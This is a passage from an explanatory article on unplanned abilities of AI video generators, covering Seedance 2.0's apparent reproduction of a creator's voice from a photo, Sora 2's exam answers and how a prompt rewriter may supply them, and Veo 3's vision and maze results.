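The accounts differ more on what else the model got right. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the model reproduced Pan's voice, his office and a rear view of his body from a single photo. In HK01's account, the model produced the voice from Pan's portrait, then used a separate photo of the front of MediaStorm's office building to generate a moving shot that showed another side of the building almost exactly as it is. HK01's version is more detailed and probably more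 accurate, and Sixth Tone's "rear view" may originally have referred to the far side of the building.

ByteDance reacted the same day, according to TechNode. A Jimeng staff member told a group of users that Seedance 2.0 would not accept material showing real people as a "subject reference" for the time being. etnet's *【ＡＩ】字節Seedance2.0爆紅後急停真人素材參考能力，被指無授權下用名人聲樣訓練模型* prints the full message, which refers to keeping the creative environment healthy and does not mention voices. Jimeng's website then began to refuse real faces. Sing Tao Headline's *Seedance2.0｜AI生成逼真港产片式《龙珠》 真人素材应用煞停* (2026) reported that users of the Jimeng and Doubao phone apps had to record their own face and voice before they could appear in a video. Seedance 2.0 officially launched on Thursday 12 February.

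### Why the model has to choose a voice

Seedance 2.0 generates sound and picture together. ByteDance has published little about how it does this, but the technical report on its predecessor, *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), describes a diffusion transformer with two branches that exchange information about the picture and the sound. The shape of a mouth and the speech can therefore affect each other.

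If the person in the picture talks, the soundtrack needs a voice, and every voice has some pitch, accent and tone. The user can specify one by uploading a recording or describing it. Otherwise the network has to fill it in from whatever else it has received. In the language of probability, training teaches the network to approximate

$$p(\text{voice} \mid \text{picture}, \text{text})$$

which is how likely each voice is, given the picture and the text. Each new clip draws one voice from this distribution. For a stranger's face, the distribution should be broad and cover the voices of many people who look similar. But if one man's face appeared with the same voice in hundreds of training clips, the distribution for his face could be narrow and centred on his real voice. Ordinary training could produce both results without anyone building a tool that looks up voices by face.

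ByteDance planned for the sound to suit the picture. In describing its tests, *Seedance 1.5 pro* says that when the user supplies an image, the sound is "explicitly conditioned on the visual cues" in it. This is a reason to expect a voice that fits Pan's face, but not Pan's own voice.

Some press reports nevertheless described the ability as something ByteDance had built. TechNode called it a "feature", and The News International's *ByteDance suspends viral Seedance 2.0 photo-to-voice feature* also called it a "photo-to-voice tool". Neither gives evidence that ByteDance designed it, and TechNode writes that Pan "discovered" it. ByteDance's technical report of April 2026, *Seedance 2.0*, lists 20 supported combinations of task and input. Users can have the model copy a voice by supplying audio or video, but the report does not mention getting a person's voice from a photo. ByteDance suspended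 the use of real people as references, which also stopped people from using the model as Pan had.

### Recall or a good guess

Pan believed that ByteDance had trained Seedance 2.0 on many of MediaStorm's videos, so the model had in effect learned which voice went with his face. He said he had neither authorised this nor been paid for it. According to NOWnews' *AI能拍電影了！字節跳動推Seedance2.0 影視颶風Tim認：有點恐怖*, he suspected that some video platform's terms had permitted it. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that ByteDance has not disclosed the training data. However, Pan's videos are easy to find and show his face and voice together for hours.

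The office building is better evidence for recall than the voice. A photo of the front contains little information about the other side, so a network guessing from other buildings should produce a believable side rather than the real one. However, MediaStorm's own staff judged the match, and some office buildings look much the same from every side. If Sixth Tone is right about a rear view of Pan's body, that adds very little, because a portrait already shows most of what matters, such as his hair and build. The building photo was also a separate upload, so the match is only indirect evidence about the voice. It suggests that footage of MediaStorm was in the training data, which makes recall of Pan's voice more likely but doesn't prove it.

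Other software in the product might have recognised Pan and added his name to the prompt. But a written prompt cannot contain the sound of a voice, so unless the software also fetched a recording, the video network must still have learned his voice in training.

Alternatively, the model may have inferred a suitable voice from Pan's apparent age, sex and build. Researchers have built systems to do this, with modest results. In *Residual-guided Personalized Speech Synthesis based on Face Image* (2022), 12 listeners compared artificial speech with the real person's voice and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. Speech made from a photo scored 2.12, and speech made from a recording of the person scored 2.43. The system imitated people poorly even from a recording, so the small gap does not show that a photo is nearly as good.

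*FaceSpeak* (2025) reports that listeners preferred the voices it generated for portraits to those from competing systems. However, they judged which voice was closer to the portrait's style, and many voices could suit the same face.

Research on generating faces from voices points to the same limit. *Speech2Face* (2019) describes a system that reconstructed faces from six seconds of speech. The faces looked close to average but reflected the speaker's age, gender and ethnicity. In *Reconstructing faces from voices* (2019), the generated face was recognisably a different person who shared such traits with the speaker. Seedance 2.0 is much newer and may infer more from a face than these systems did from a voice. Still, a photo reveals little about someone's accent or habits of speech, and inferring a voice from his photo would most likely have given Pan the voice of another man of about his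 age.

People may also have overrated the likeness, because Pan and his viewers knew whose voice they were supposed to hear. In *Face and voice identity matching accuracy is not improved*, participants decided whether an unfamiliar face and voice belonged to the same person. They recognised true pairs slightly more often than chance but could not reliably reject false ones, because they tended to answer "same". *Explaining face-voice matching decisions* also reports chance-level accuracy and systematic biases in people's answers. However, *Matching Unfamiliar Voices to Static and Dynamic Faces* (Huestegge, 2019) cites earlier studies which found that people can match unfamiliar voices to faces.

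This bias could easily make a merely plausible voice seem right to a stranger. It is a less convincing explanation of Pan's own reaction, because he regularly hears recordings of himself in his work. Many of his viewers also know his voice well.

A bigger problem is that HK01 and the other outlets do not report how many clips Pan made. If, for example, one in 50 plausible voices would pass for his, ten clips would include at least one match about 18% of the time, even if the model had no information about his voice.

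ByteDance's tests are another reason for caution. When evaluators gave Seedance 2.0 a picture of a person and a voice recording, its videos scored 2.37 out of 5 for matching the references, compared with 3.18 with a picture alone. The score covers both appearance and voice, so it does not show how good the voices were. But if the model often has trouble combining a face with a supplied voice, a near-perfect voice from a face alone would be surprising, unless the model had learned that voice from far more than one short recording.

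Recall is the most likely of the three explanations, mainly because of the building and because so much footage of Pan is public, but the evidence is only one man's demonstration.

### A test that would separate the explanations

An experimenter would need two groups of volunteers, one with many hours of public video and one with none. ByteDance could check both groups against its training data, while an outsider would have to rely on what the volunteers said about themselves. Each volunteer would provide a new photo with a plain background. The experimenter would remove the file name and other identifying data, then upload the photo from an account unconnected to the volunteer.

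The model would then make five clips of each person saying the same sentence. Listeners who did not know the volunteers would hear only the audio from a clip, then real recordings of four people, and pick the person whose voice matched. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The three wrong choices should be people of the same sex and of similar age and accent, because otherwise the model could score well by producing a voice of the right general type.

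If the model recalls voices, listeners should do well for the people with public videos and score close to 25% for the others. If it infers voices from faces, listeners should score about the same for both groups. Those scores would exceed 25% only if a face reveals something about the voice beyond sex, age and accent. If people merely overrate the likeness, listeners should score about 25% for both groups, even if those who see the face and know the name call the match excellent.

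Comparing the five clips of each person would provide a further check, because a recalled voice should stay much the same from clip to clip, while guesses would probably vary. But clips of the same person are not independent evidence, so recruiting more volunteers would be more useful than making more clips of each.

Earlier studies used parts of this design. *AnyoneNet* (2021) compared speech made from a face with speech made from a recording of either the same person or a random person of the same gender. In *Matching novel face and voice identity using static and dynamic facial images*, people heard a voice for two seconds and chose between two faces, so chance was 50%. This simpler test would show whether a voice from Seedance 2.0 suits a face, but not whether it is that person's own.

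Neither HK01 nor Sixth Tone describes a blind comparison of Pan's clips or a trial with an unknown person. The only voice-copying tests in ByteDance's April report use a voice supplied by the user. ByteDance is in the best position to run the full experiment, since its February restrictions stop outsiders from simply uploading photos of volunteers.

### Who could be harmed

Pan asked his viewers whether their families could tell such a video from a real one. NOWnews reports that some people feared criminals would use photos of relatives to make ransom videos that older people would believe.

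How many people are at risk depends on which explanation is right. If Seedance 2.0 reproduces voices from its training data, the main victims would be people with a lot of public video, such as actors, politicians and online presenters. A private person would get a stranger's voice, which close relatives might notice but which might still deceive somebody who has never heard the real one. If the model can infer an individual's voice from a face, anyone whose photo is online is at risk.

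Safeguards designed for planned abilities can also miss unplanned ones. A company that offers voice cloning can ask for proof of consent when a user uploads a recording. Pan did not upload one, so such a check would not have been triggered. ByteDance instead blocked photos of real people, which stopped Pan's method but did not remove what the network had learned.

Users could still generate videos of famous people without a photo. On 11 February the director Ruairi Robinson posted a Seedance 2.0 clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which he said he had made with a two-line prompt. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices as well as their likenesses (Thubron, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 AI video generator sparks Hollywood outcry after viral clip*, 2026). In a statement quoted by Asia Financial, ByteDance promised stronger safeguards for intellectual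 property and likeness but did not describe them (*ByteDance Vows Changes Amid Hollywood Anger Over AI Video Model*, 2026).

On 15 February, an executive at Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese short-video app, announced a broader restriction, according to a timeline in Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). Seedance 2.0 would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters. ByteDance paused the model's international release in March because of the copyright dispute, and later made it available in its video editor CapCut.

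Hollywood's complaints were the main reason for the most recent restrictions. In August, ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance after a dispute with the Motion Picture Association, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports a study in which Seedance 2.5, released in July, blocked attempts to make deepfakes of Hollywood stars. It is unclear whether these safeguards would protect someone like Pan, or whether ByteDance still enforces its February ban on using real people as references.

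ByteDance now also offers a model that generates only sound, Seed Audio 1.5, through Jimeng. It makes up to six minutes of dialogue, sound effects and music and accepts pictures and video as input, according to 智东西's *实测音频版Seedance！6分钟影视级声景直出，已上线即梦* (2026). If a user gives it silent footage of a well-known person and asks for dialogue without specifying a voice, the model has to supply one, as Seedance 2.0 did with Pan's photo.

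## Sora 2 answers exam questions inside its videos

In autumn 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI tested Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI had released that September, on ten random questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. It asked Sora 2 for videos of a professor holding up a sheet of paper with the letter of the right answer. Sora 2 scored 55% and OpenAI's language model GPT-5 scored 72%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora 2 answers science questions directly in its generated videos*.

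Answering exam questions was far from the use OpenAI had advertised for Sora 2. The company launched the model in a social app where people could make videos, remix other people's, and put themselves or their friends into them.

Epoch AI warned that a language model might rewrite the prompt to include the answer before Sora 2 made the video. The letter of an answer is easy to put into a written prompt, unlike a voice.

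### What ten questions can show

Nobody can get five and a half questions right in a single sitting, so Epoch AI presumably made several videos per question and averaged the results. Averaging evens out the luck of the random noise, but not the luck of which ten questions came up. The usual measure of that second kind of luck is the standard error. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, it is at most about

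$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

or 16 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 55% give a range from roughly 24% to 86%. Random guessing scores 25% on average. In the paper that introduced GPQA, which Belshaw quotes in a blog post, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%. Epoch AI's result therefore fits almost anything from guessing to better than an expert.

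GPT-5's score has the same problem. Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at 84.5% on the full GPQA Diamond, about 12 points higher than on the ten questions. A difference that large is not unusual, since a model that gets 84.5% of questions right will get seven or fewer out of ten about one time in five. The gap between Sora 2 and GPT-5 is less than two questions.

The test showed that Sora 2 could produce legible answers to hard questions, and that they were right more often than most people would have expected from a video generator. Measuring its accuracy required a much larger exam.

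### A larger exam

In *Thinking with Video* (2025), Tong, Mou and colleagues introduced VideoThinkBench, a benchmark of 1,453 exam questions from existing tests and 2,696 visual puzzles.

Sora 2 received each exam question as text in the prompt and as a picture showing the whole question. In the mathematics tests, the researchers prompted it to make a ten-second video in which the solution appears on a whiteboard and a voice gives only the final answer. The language model GPT-4o marked the writing in the last frame and the spoken answer separately. When people checked 173 of its decisions, they agreed with 97.7% of those on speech and 89.6% of those on the last frame.

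In the revised version of the paper, from April 2026, the researchers report these scores:

| Test | Questions | Sora 2, spoken | Sora 2, last frame | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 185 | 98.9% | 75.7% | 100.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 100 | 92.0% | 67.0% | 99.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 57.6% | 51.5% | 85.7% |
| MMMU (university questions with pictures) | 100 | 69.2% | 38.3% | 77.0% |

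The GPQA row supports Epoch AI's finding. With 198 questions, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, so Sora 2 clearly did better than guessing and worse than GPT-5. Both models are now well behind the best language models, which score about 95% as of September 2026, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

Tong and colleagues tested whether Sora 2 scored well because its training data contained the questions and their answers. They had language models write new versions of the GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, with the same structure but different numbers and sometimes a different story. Sora 2's score for spoken answers went from 98.9% to 100% on GSM8K and from 92% to 91% on MATH-500. Some part of the system was evidently doing the arithmetic rather than recalling memorised answers.

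The written solutions suggest that the video network did not work out the answers itself. The researchers took 115 cases in which both the written and the spoken answer were correct, and read the working on the whiteboard. Only 16 of the solutions (13.91%) were completely correct. Another 29.57% followed a correct line of reasoning but contained writing errors, and 43.48% were unreadable or logically wrong. In the rest, the working was missing or the question didn't need any.

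Sora 2 repeatedly shows garbled working followed by the right answer, so it is reasonable to suspect that the answer came from outside the video model. But the garbled working doesn't prove this. A diffusion model works on all the frames at once, so the writing need not show how the system reached its answer. Long passages of text are also harder to draw than a single number.

The spoken scores are also what one would expect if the network received the answer ready-made and could say it reliably but often failed to write it down. On GSM8K, every video with the right answer in its last frame also had it in its soundtrack, while nearly a quarter of the videos had it only in the soundtrack.

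### Turning the rewriter off

Sora 2 gives users no control over prompt rewriting, so Tong and colleagues turned to Alibaba's Wan 2.5, which has a setting that switches its rewriter on or off. They gave it questions from GSM8K, MMMU and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ran each test both ways. Judged on the last frame, the results were:

| Test | Rewriter off | Rewriter on |
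|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| MMLU | 0.0% | 74.1% |
| MMMU | 2.0% | 47.0% |

With the rewriter off, Wan 2.5 also gave no correct spoken answers in any of the three tests.

In one of the arithmetic problems, the rewriter supplied the solution before the video was generated. The question was how many children are in a park with six girls and twice as many boys. The user's prompt asked for a step-by-step solution on the whiteboard, ending with a line in the form "The answer is ... (final answer)". The rewriter turned this into a description of a hand writing that there are 6 girls, 2 × 6 = 12 boys and 18 children in total, and a voice saying that the answer is 18. The video network then only had to draw and speak what the prompt described. Without the rewriter, the network misspelled the question and copied the pattern for the last line onto the whiteboard with the placeholder still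 in it.

The score of zero on MMLU is odd, because guessing among four options should give about 25%. The network must usually have failed to give any recognisable answer, as in the park example. The style of the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The network might have done better with a fuller prompt that was closer to the training captions and still left out the answer, but the prompt that the researchers list for MMLU was already long. It described the background, the layout and the typeface, and left only the line for the correct answer to fill in.

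A stricter test would replace the rewriter's text with a human-written prompt in the same style that contains a wrong answer, such as 19 children instead of 18. A video showing 19 would mean the network copied the answer from the prompt, while one showing 18 would mean the network can do some arithmetic.

Tong and colleagues conclude that nearly all of Wan 2.5's success on exams comes from its rewriter, and that the same may be true of Sora 2. In its February 2024 report on the first Sora, OpenAI wrote that it used GPT to expand short prompts into long captions before the video model received them, and it probably kept this step for Sora 2. The two systems' scores are also similar when Wan's rewriter is on. On GSM8K, judged on the last frame, Wan 2.5 scored 78.4% and Sora 2 scored 75.7%.

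Sora 2's results also look like those of a language model. It got nearly every school arithmetic problem right, but on two years of the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, its spoken answers were right only 46.7% and 36.7% of the time. GPT-5, on its high setting, scored about 95% on both. A company would probably choose a fast, cheap language model to rewrite millions of prompts, and such a model might well get scores like Sora 2's.

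Many MMMU questions depend on a picture, so a rewriter could not answer them reliably unless it also received the picture. Wan 2.5's score rose from 2% to 47% when the researchers turned the rewriter on, which suggests that its rewriter does receive pictures. If Sora 2 has a similar rewriter, that would explain its score of 69.2%. Wan 2.5's result also makes it more plausible that a rewriter could read the notes people draw on a first frame for Veo 3, although neither score is direct evidence about Google's system.

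None of this proves that Sora 2 relies on a rewriter to answer the questions. Wan 2.5 comes from a different company, and OpenAI might have given Sora 2 language abilities another way, such as by connecting a language model directly to the video network, as in UniVideo. Only a test of Sora 2 with any rewriter switched off could settle the question.

Tong and colleagues also tested other systems on a smaller set of 250 exam questions. Sora 2 averaged 67.6% for speech and 57.1% for the last frame, while Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, which makes one still picture, averaged 66.0%. A still picture did about as well, so the exam answers can't depend much on working through the problem over the course of a video. ByteDance's older Seedance 1.0 Pro and a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 got every question wrong.

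### Puzzles that Sora 2 solves by drawing

The visual half of the benchmark gives a very different picture.

| Test | Items | Sora 2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeballing puzzles | 1,050 | 40.2% | 29.7% | 26.5% | 35.1% |
| Mazes | 150 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pattern puzzles | 496 | 66.2% | 86.8% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 5.3% |

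The eyeballing puzzles require a judgement about geometry, such as where three lines would meet if extended. Each has five marked options, so guessing scores 20%. Sora 2 was prompted to draw the construction, mark the right option in red and say its letter aloud. A program checked every fifth frame to see which option was red, and took the most common one as the answer. Checking only the last frame gave a lower score, 33.4%, partly because some videos ended in a black screen or television colour bars.

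The spoken answers scored only 28.0%, lower than the drawn ones, although speech had been more accurate than writing in the mathematics exams. If a rewriter had solved the puzzles and put the answer letters into the prompts, the spoken answers should have been correct at least as often as the drawn ones.

Some individual puzzles make this much clearer. When Sora 2 had to extend three lines and mark the point where they met, its drawings were right 88% of the time and its spoken answers 22%. GPT-5 scored 16% on the same puzzle, so a language model of that quality could hardly have supplied the network with the correct position. In another puzzle, a band covers the middle of a picture, and the solver must find which arc on the right continues the arc on the left. Sora 2 removed the band and joined the arcs. Its drawings were right 68% of the time, compared with 12% for its spoken answers.

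The researchers then made five videos of each arc puzzle and took the most common answer. The score for drawings rose to 90%, while the score for speech stayed at 12%. Voting helps only when the right answer tends to come up more often than any single wrong one, which was true of the drawings but not of the speech.

Sora 2's advantage does not extend to every kind of geometry. When asked to find the right angle in a triangle formed by three of five points, Sora 2 scored 16%, no better than guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60%. Sora 2 did best when the answer followed from extending or completing something already in the picture. GPT-5's overall score of 29.7% is also not far above guessing, so beating it by about ten points is a modest achievement.

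The maze result needs similar caution. Sora 2 solved 20 of 50 square mazes and none of the 100 hexagonal or circular ones, for an overall score of 13.3%. A program accepted a solution only if an unbroken red line joined the two ends and no red pixel touched a wall. That rule strongly favors systems that draw over those that write text, so the language models' scores of zero are weak evidence about whether they could find the way out. Image generators are a better comparison because they also draw. On a smaller set, Sora 2 solved 35.3% of the square mazes, while Nano Banana Pro and four other image generators solved none. Veo 3.1, another video model, also solved none, so being a video model is not enough to solve these mazes.

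On the pattern puzzles, where the solver fills in a missing colour or shape, Sora 2 scored well below the language models even though the scoring favoured it. People judged its answer from the frame closest to the correct solution, so a video that showed the right answer and then changed it could still count as correct. The language models also had an advantage, because they could choose from a list of options in half of the ten puzzle types.

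Sora 2 did worst on ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Sora 2 got every cell right, as the test requires, in 1.3% of the tasks. The researchers reviewed 100 of its attempts by hand and judged 3 fully correct and 14 mostly correct, meaning that the video seemed to follow the rule but got details wrong. In 42 attempts, Sora 2 left the answer area untouched.

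The language models also did badly, so Sora 2's low score doesn't set it apart from them. Sora 2 got at least 65% of the pixels right in 130 of the 1,000 tasks when it saw all of a task's examples, compared with 95 when it saw only one. This is a small sign of in-context learning, which later studies of video models examined more closely.

Other tests also found a real but limited ability. VMEvalKit Team's *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) reports that Sora 2 had a success rate above 60% on its visual reasoning tasks. In a later, larger test described in The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling*, both Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 did much worse than people.

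### The product or the video network

The ability Epoch AI found most likely belongs to the product as a whole. A user could type in a science question and get back a video with the right answer more often than not, whichever part of the system supplied the answer. But if the answer came from a prompt rewriter, a component meant to improve short prompts, the finding is weak evidence of what a network learns from video. OpenAI trains its language models to answer questions and advertises them for it, so the unplanned part would be that the rewriter solved the problem and the video network put the solution on a whiteboard.

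For the eyeballing puzzles, the video network is the more likely source of the answers. The drawn answers were much better than the spoken ones, and on some puzzles they beat every language model in the comparison. This argument is similar to Google DeepMind's check on Veo 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the added evidence of two answers from the same video, but it is still indirect. Tong and colleagues switched off Wan 2.5's rewriter only for exam questions, not for the geometry puzzles. If the geometry score had stayed the same without the rewriter, that would have been the best evidence that a video network can solve such puzzles by drawing.

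The phrase "thinking with video" therefore fits the geometry puzzles much better than the exams. The researchers also average the two kinds of task into one score, which mixes results that probably come from different parts of the system.

### OpenAI withdraws Sora 2

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, website and API (which programmers and researchers use to send requests to the model). According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not offer video generation in ChatGPT either. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson said that the Sora team would continue to work on simulating the world, now for robotics.

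The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Without the API, outsiders have no official way to repeat Epoch AI's ten questions, add more, or try the geometry puzzles with new prompts. OpenAI also plans to delete users' Sora data permanently, so researchers will lose any test videos they did not save.

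Tong and colleagues have published their benchmark, so anyone can run it on newer video models. But a high score from one of those models would not show how Sora 2 got its answers. Running Sora 2 on the same exams without any rewriter would settle the question, but only OpenAI could still do that, if it has kept the model.

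## Veo 3 performs vision tasks and solves mazes

In September 2025, shortly before Epoch AI tested Sora 2, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Veo 3 could perform dozens of vision tasks it had not been trained for, from tracing the edges of objects to solving mazes. Computer scientists usually build a separate model for each such task. The DeepMind researchers think video models will replace most of these models, as language models replaced specialised programs for translation and answering questions.

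The researchers simply prompted the public version of Veo 3 with a first frame and a written instruction. They made 18,384 eight-second videos. The informal test of 62 tasks, which included editing from doodles, used 744 of them, 12 per task. The other 17,640 were for seven larger tests with stricter scoring, which also included the older Veo 2.

### Four groups of tasks

The researchers sort the tasks into four groups (perception, modelling, manipulation and reasoning), each of which builds on the ones before it.

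Perception means getting information out of a picture. Veo 3 turned a photo into a drawing of its edges in 11 of 12 videos and removed four kinds of noise from a picture in all 12. The researchers say noise removal is the only perception task that video models are explicitly trained for. Veo 3 also succeeded every time with a well-known picture of black blotches in which most people eventually see a Dalmatian, using a prompt that only asked for a static camera.

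The modelling tasks require Veo 3 to predict how things behave. A rock sank in 10 of 12 videos and a bottle cap floated in 7. Objects dropped on the moon fell correctly in half the videos. These tasks are the least convincing examples of unplanned capabilities, because Google built Veo to make realistic video, and an object falling into water is an ordinary thing to film.

Manipulation means changing the scene. Veo 3 removed the background from a picture in 10 of 12 videos. Given a single view of an object, it showed the object from all sides in 11 of 12. It added colour to a black-and-white picture only once.

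Reasoning tasks require several steps. Veo 3 completed a pattern of arrows in all 12 videos, but popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. It failed more often than it succeeded on 8 of the 15 reasoning tasks.

The researchers take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. The first standard is so low that Veo 3 counts as able to colour photos and sort numbers, although it failed 11 out of 12 attempts at each.

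The results also depend on what counts as a success. In one task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person used a tool to do this in 11 of the 12 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in all but one of them.

The paper also describes tasks that Veo 3 failed. It could not tie two ropes together, fit a piece into a jigsaw puzzle, find the differences between two pictures or solve a set of equations on a blackboard. When asked to show a person trying to put a golf ball into a vase with a narrow neck, it generated a video in which the ball passed through a gap too small for it.

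### Scores from the best of ten videos

The larger tests show more clearly how well Veo 3 performs, but most of the main scores come from the best of ten attempts.

| Test | Veo 3 | Comparison | What the score for Veo 3 is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 0.77 | 0.90 (specialised model) | Best of ten videos |
| Segmentation | 0.74 | 0.73 (Nano Banana) | Best frame in ten videos |
| Object extraction | 93% | 69% (guessing) | Last frame, best of ten videos |
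| 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14% (Veo 2) | Whole video, best of ten videos |

In the edge test, a program compared Veo 3's outlines with outlines that people had drawn for 50 photos. The score combines the share of Veo 3's edges that matched the human drawings with the share of human-drawn edges that Veo 3 found, and a perfect score is 1. Some of the edges counted as mistakes were real details that people had left out of their drawings, such as leaves and the pattern on car tyres.

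For the segmentation result, the researchers asked Veo 3 to paint each object a flat colour and the background green. Each object's score is the area where Veo 3's shape and the correct shape overlap, divided by the total area the two shapes cover. The researchers used 50 easy pictures, each with one to three large objects.

Veo 3's best-frame score for each picture comes from the best of 1,920 frames, taken from ten eight-second clips of 192 frames each. Someone using Veo 3 to mark out objects could not choose that frame without already knowing the answer. Google's image generator Nano Banana makes only one picture per attempt, so its nearly identical score is more useful in practice.

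For object extraction, Veo 3 had to take the animals in a photo, between one and nine of them, and line them up on a white background. A program then counted the separate shapes in the last frame. A random guess would be right one time in nine, and the chance of at least one correct guess in ten is

$$1 - \left(\frac{8}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.69$$

or 69%. Veo 3's 93% is clearly better than that, but much less impressive than it first looks. Veo 2 did about as well as guessing. The program also counted only the number of shapes, so a video could pass even if the animals had changed.

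The symmetry test is better evidence, because its scores do not depend on repeated attempts. Veo 3 received a grid with a coloured pattern on the left half and had to mirror it on the right. An answer counted only if every cell was correct. With the prompt used in the main test, Veo 3 succeeded in 42% of single attempts with familiar shapes, such as letters and hearts, and 65% with random patterns. These scores use the best frame from each video, but choosing the best frame would not produce a perfect mirror image of a random pattern by luck. The higher score on random patterns also makes it unlikely that Veo 3 was just completing symbols it had seen before. Veo 3 did far better than Veo 2 and Nano Banana, although other wordings of the prompt gave much lower scores.

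Veo 3 also had to complete visual analogies, in which one object changes and the model must change a second object in the same way. It usually got changes of colour and size right. On reflections and rotations, it scored below the 33% expected from guessing because it tended to flip or turn the object in the wrong direction. Taking the most common answer from ten videos lowered these scores further, although the same method had raised Sora 2's score on the arc-joining puzzle.

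In the last of the seven tests, three people judged edits to 30 photos. Veo 3 preserved details and textures well, although it sometimes added unwanted movement.

### What 78% means for a maze

Each maze had white paths and black walls, and Veo 3 was prompted to slide a red circle along the path to a green one. A program tracked the red circle and rejected any video in which it crossed a wall or the green circle moved. There were 50 random mazes of each size. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5 × 5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

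The success rate for a single attempt is much lower. Suppose that all the mazes are equally hard and that each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. The chance that all ten attempts fail is $(1-p)^{10}$, so

$$1 - (1-p)^{10} = 0.78$$

$$p = 1 - 0.22^{1/10} \approx 0.14$$

For Veo 2, the same calculation gives $p = 1 - 0.86^{1/10} \approx 0.015$.

| | Veo 2 | Veo 3 |
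|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in ten attempts | 14% | 78% |
| Implied success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 14% |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success | 199 | 20 |

On these assumptions, Veo 3 fails about six times out of seven. It is also about nine times as likely as Veo 2 to succeed on a given attempt, a bigger improvement than the one in the scores for ten attempts. Veo 2 needs about ten attempts to match Veo 3's chance of success on one.

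However, the mazes were probably not equally hard. If Veo 3 always solved 39 of the 50 mazes and never solved the other 11, it would score 78% whether it had one attempt or ten. The average success rate per attempt could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 78%, but it is probably much closer to 14%, because the researchers report that scores kept rising up to ten attempts with no sign of levelling off. In one of the 62 informal tasks, Veo 3 had to show a mouse finding its way through a maze to some cheese, and it succeeded in 2 of 12 videos (17%).

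Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, show that mazes of the same size can differ widely in difficulty. They tested two open-weight models, Wan 2.2 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5, on moving an elf across a grid to a present without stepping on frozen lakes. On 10 × 10 grids, the success rate was 41.2% when the present was in a random place and zero when it was in the far corner. The length of the route mattered much more than the number of lakes, and success fell sharply at about 12 steps.

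Even a 14% success rate does not show how Veo 3 solves mazes. Suppose the route through a small maze has three forks, each with two branches. A model that kept the circle on the white path but chose a branch at random at each fork would solve the maze one time in eight. In ten attempts, it would succeed at least once about 74% of the time, close to Veo 3's score. The result is good evidence that Veo 3 can move an object along a path without crossing walls, but weaker evidence that it can plan a route.

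Much of the improvement over Veo 2 may also have come from obeying the rules better rather than from planning, because Veo 2 failed mainly by making illegal moves early in the video. A better test of planning would use mazes with routes of equal length but different numbers of forks. If Veo 3 were guessing, each extra fork would halve its success rate.

So Veo 3 "can" solve mazes only in the sense that it sometimes produces a correct solution.

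Nano Banana, which drew the whole route in one image, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed all the irregular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when given them as text, with symbols for walls and spaces, but did worse on 9 × 9 mazes. It generally struggled with mazes shown as pictures.

Veo 3.1 failed all the square mazes in Tong and colleagues' test, which required it to draw a line, while Google DeepMind's mazes required the model to move a circle. A model may be able to do one and not the other, so the failure doesn't mean that the newer version was worse.

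### Where a language model may have helped

Veo 3 filled in a simple 4 × 4 Sudoku correctly in 8 of 12 videos, but the researchers think the prompt rewriter, not the video network, probably solved their Sudokus. Otherwise, this would be one of Veo 3's better reasoning results.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro alone the pictures from three other tasks: the mazes, the symmetry test and a task in which a robot drives to a blue area. Gemini could not solve any of them reliably. Its main difficulty with the mazes was evidently reading the picture, since it could solve small mazes given as text. A prompt rewriter that read pictures better than Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore have written the correct route into the prompt, but there is no evidence that Google's rewriter read them better.

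The check did not cover most of the 62 tasks, but many of them hardly need it. The results for edges and segmentation almost certainly come from the video network, because a rewriter cannot describe the exact position of every edge in a photo. The source is less certain for tasks whose answers fit into a few words, such as a Sudoku digit. In the analogy test, a rewriter could easily have added that the missing object should be green or larger.

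### Chain-of-frames

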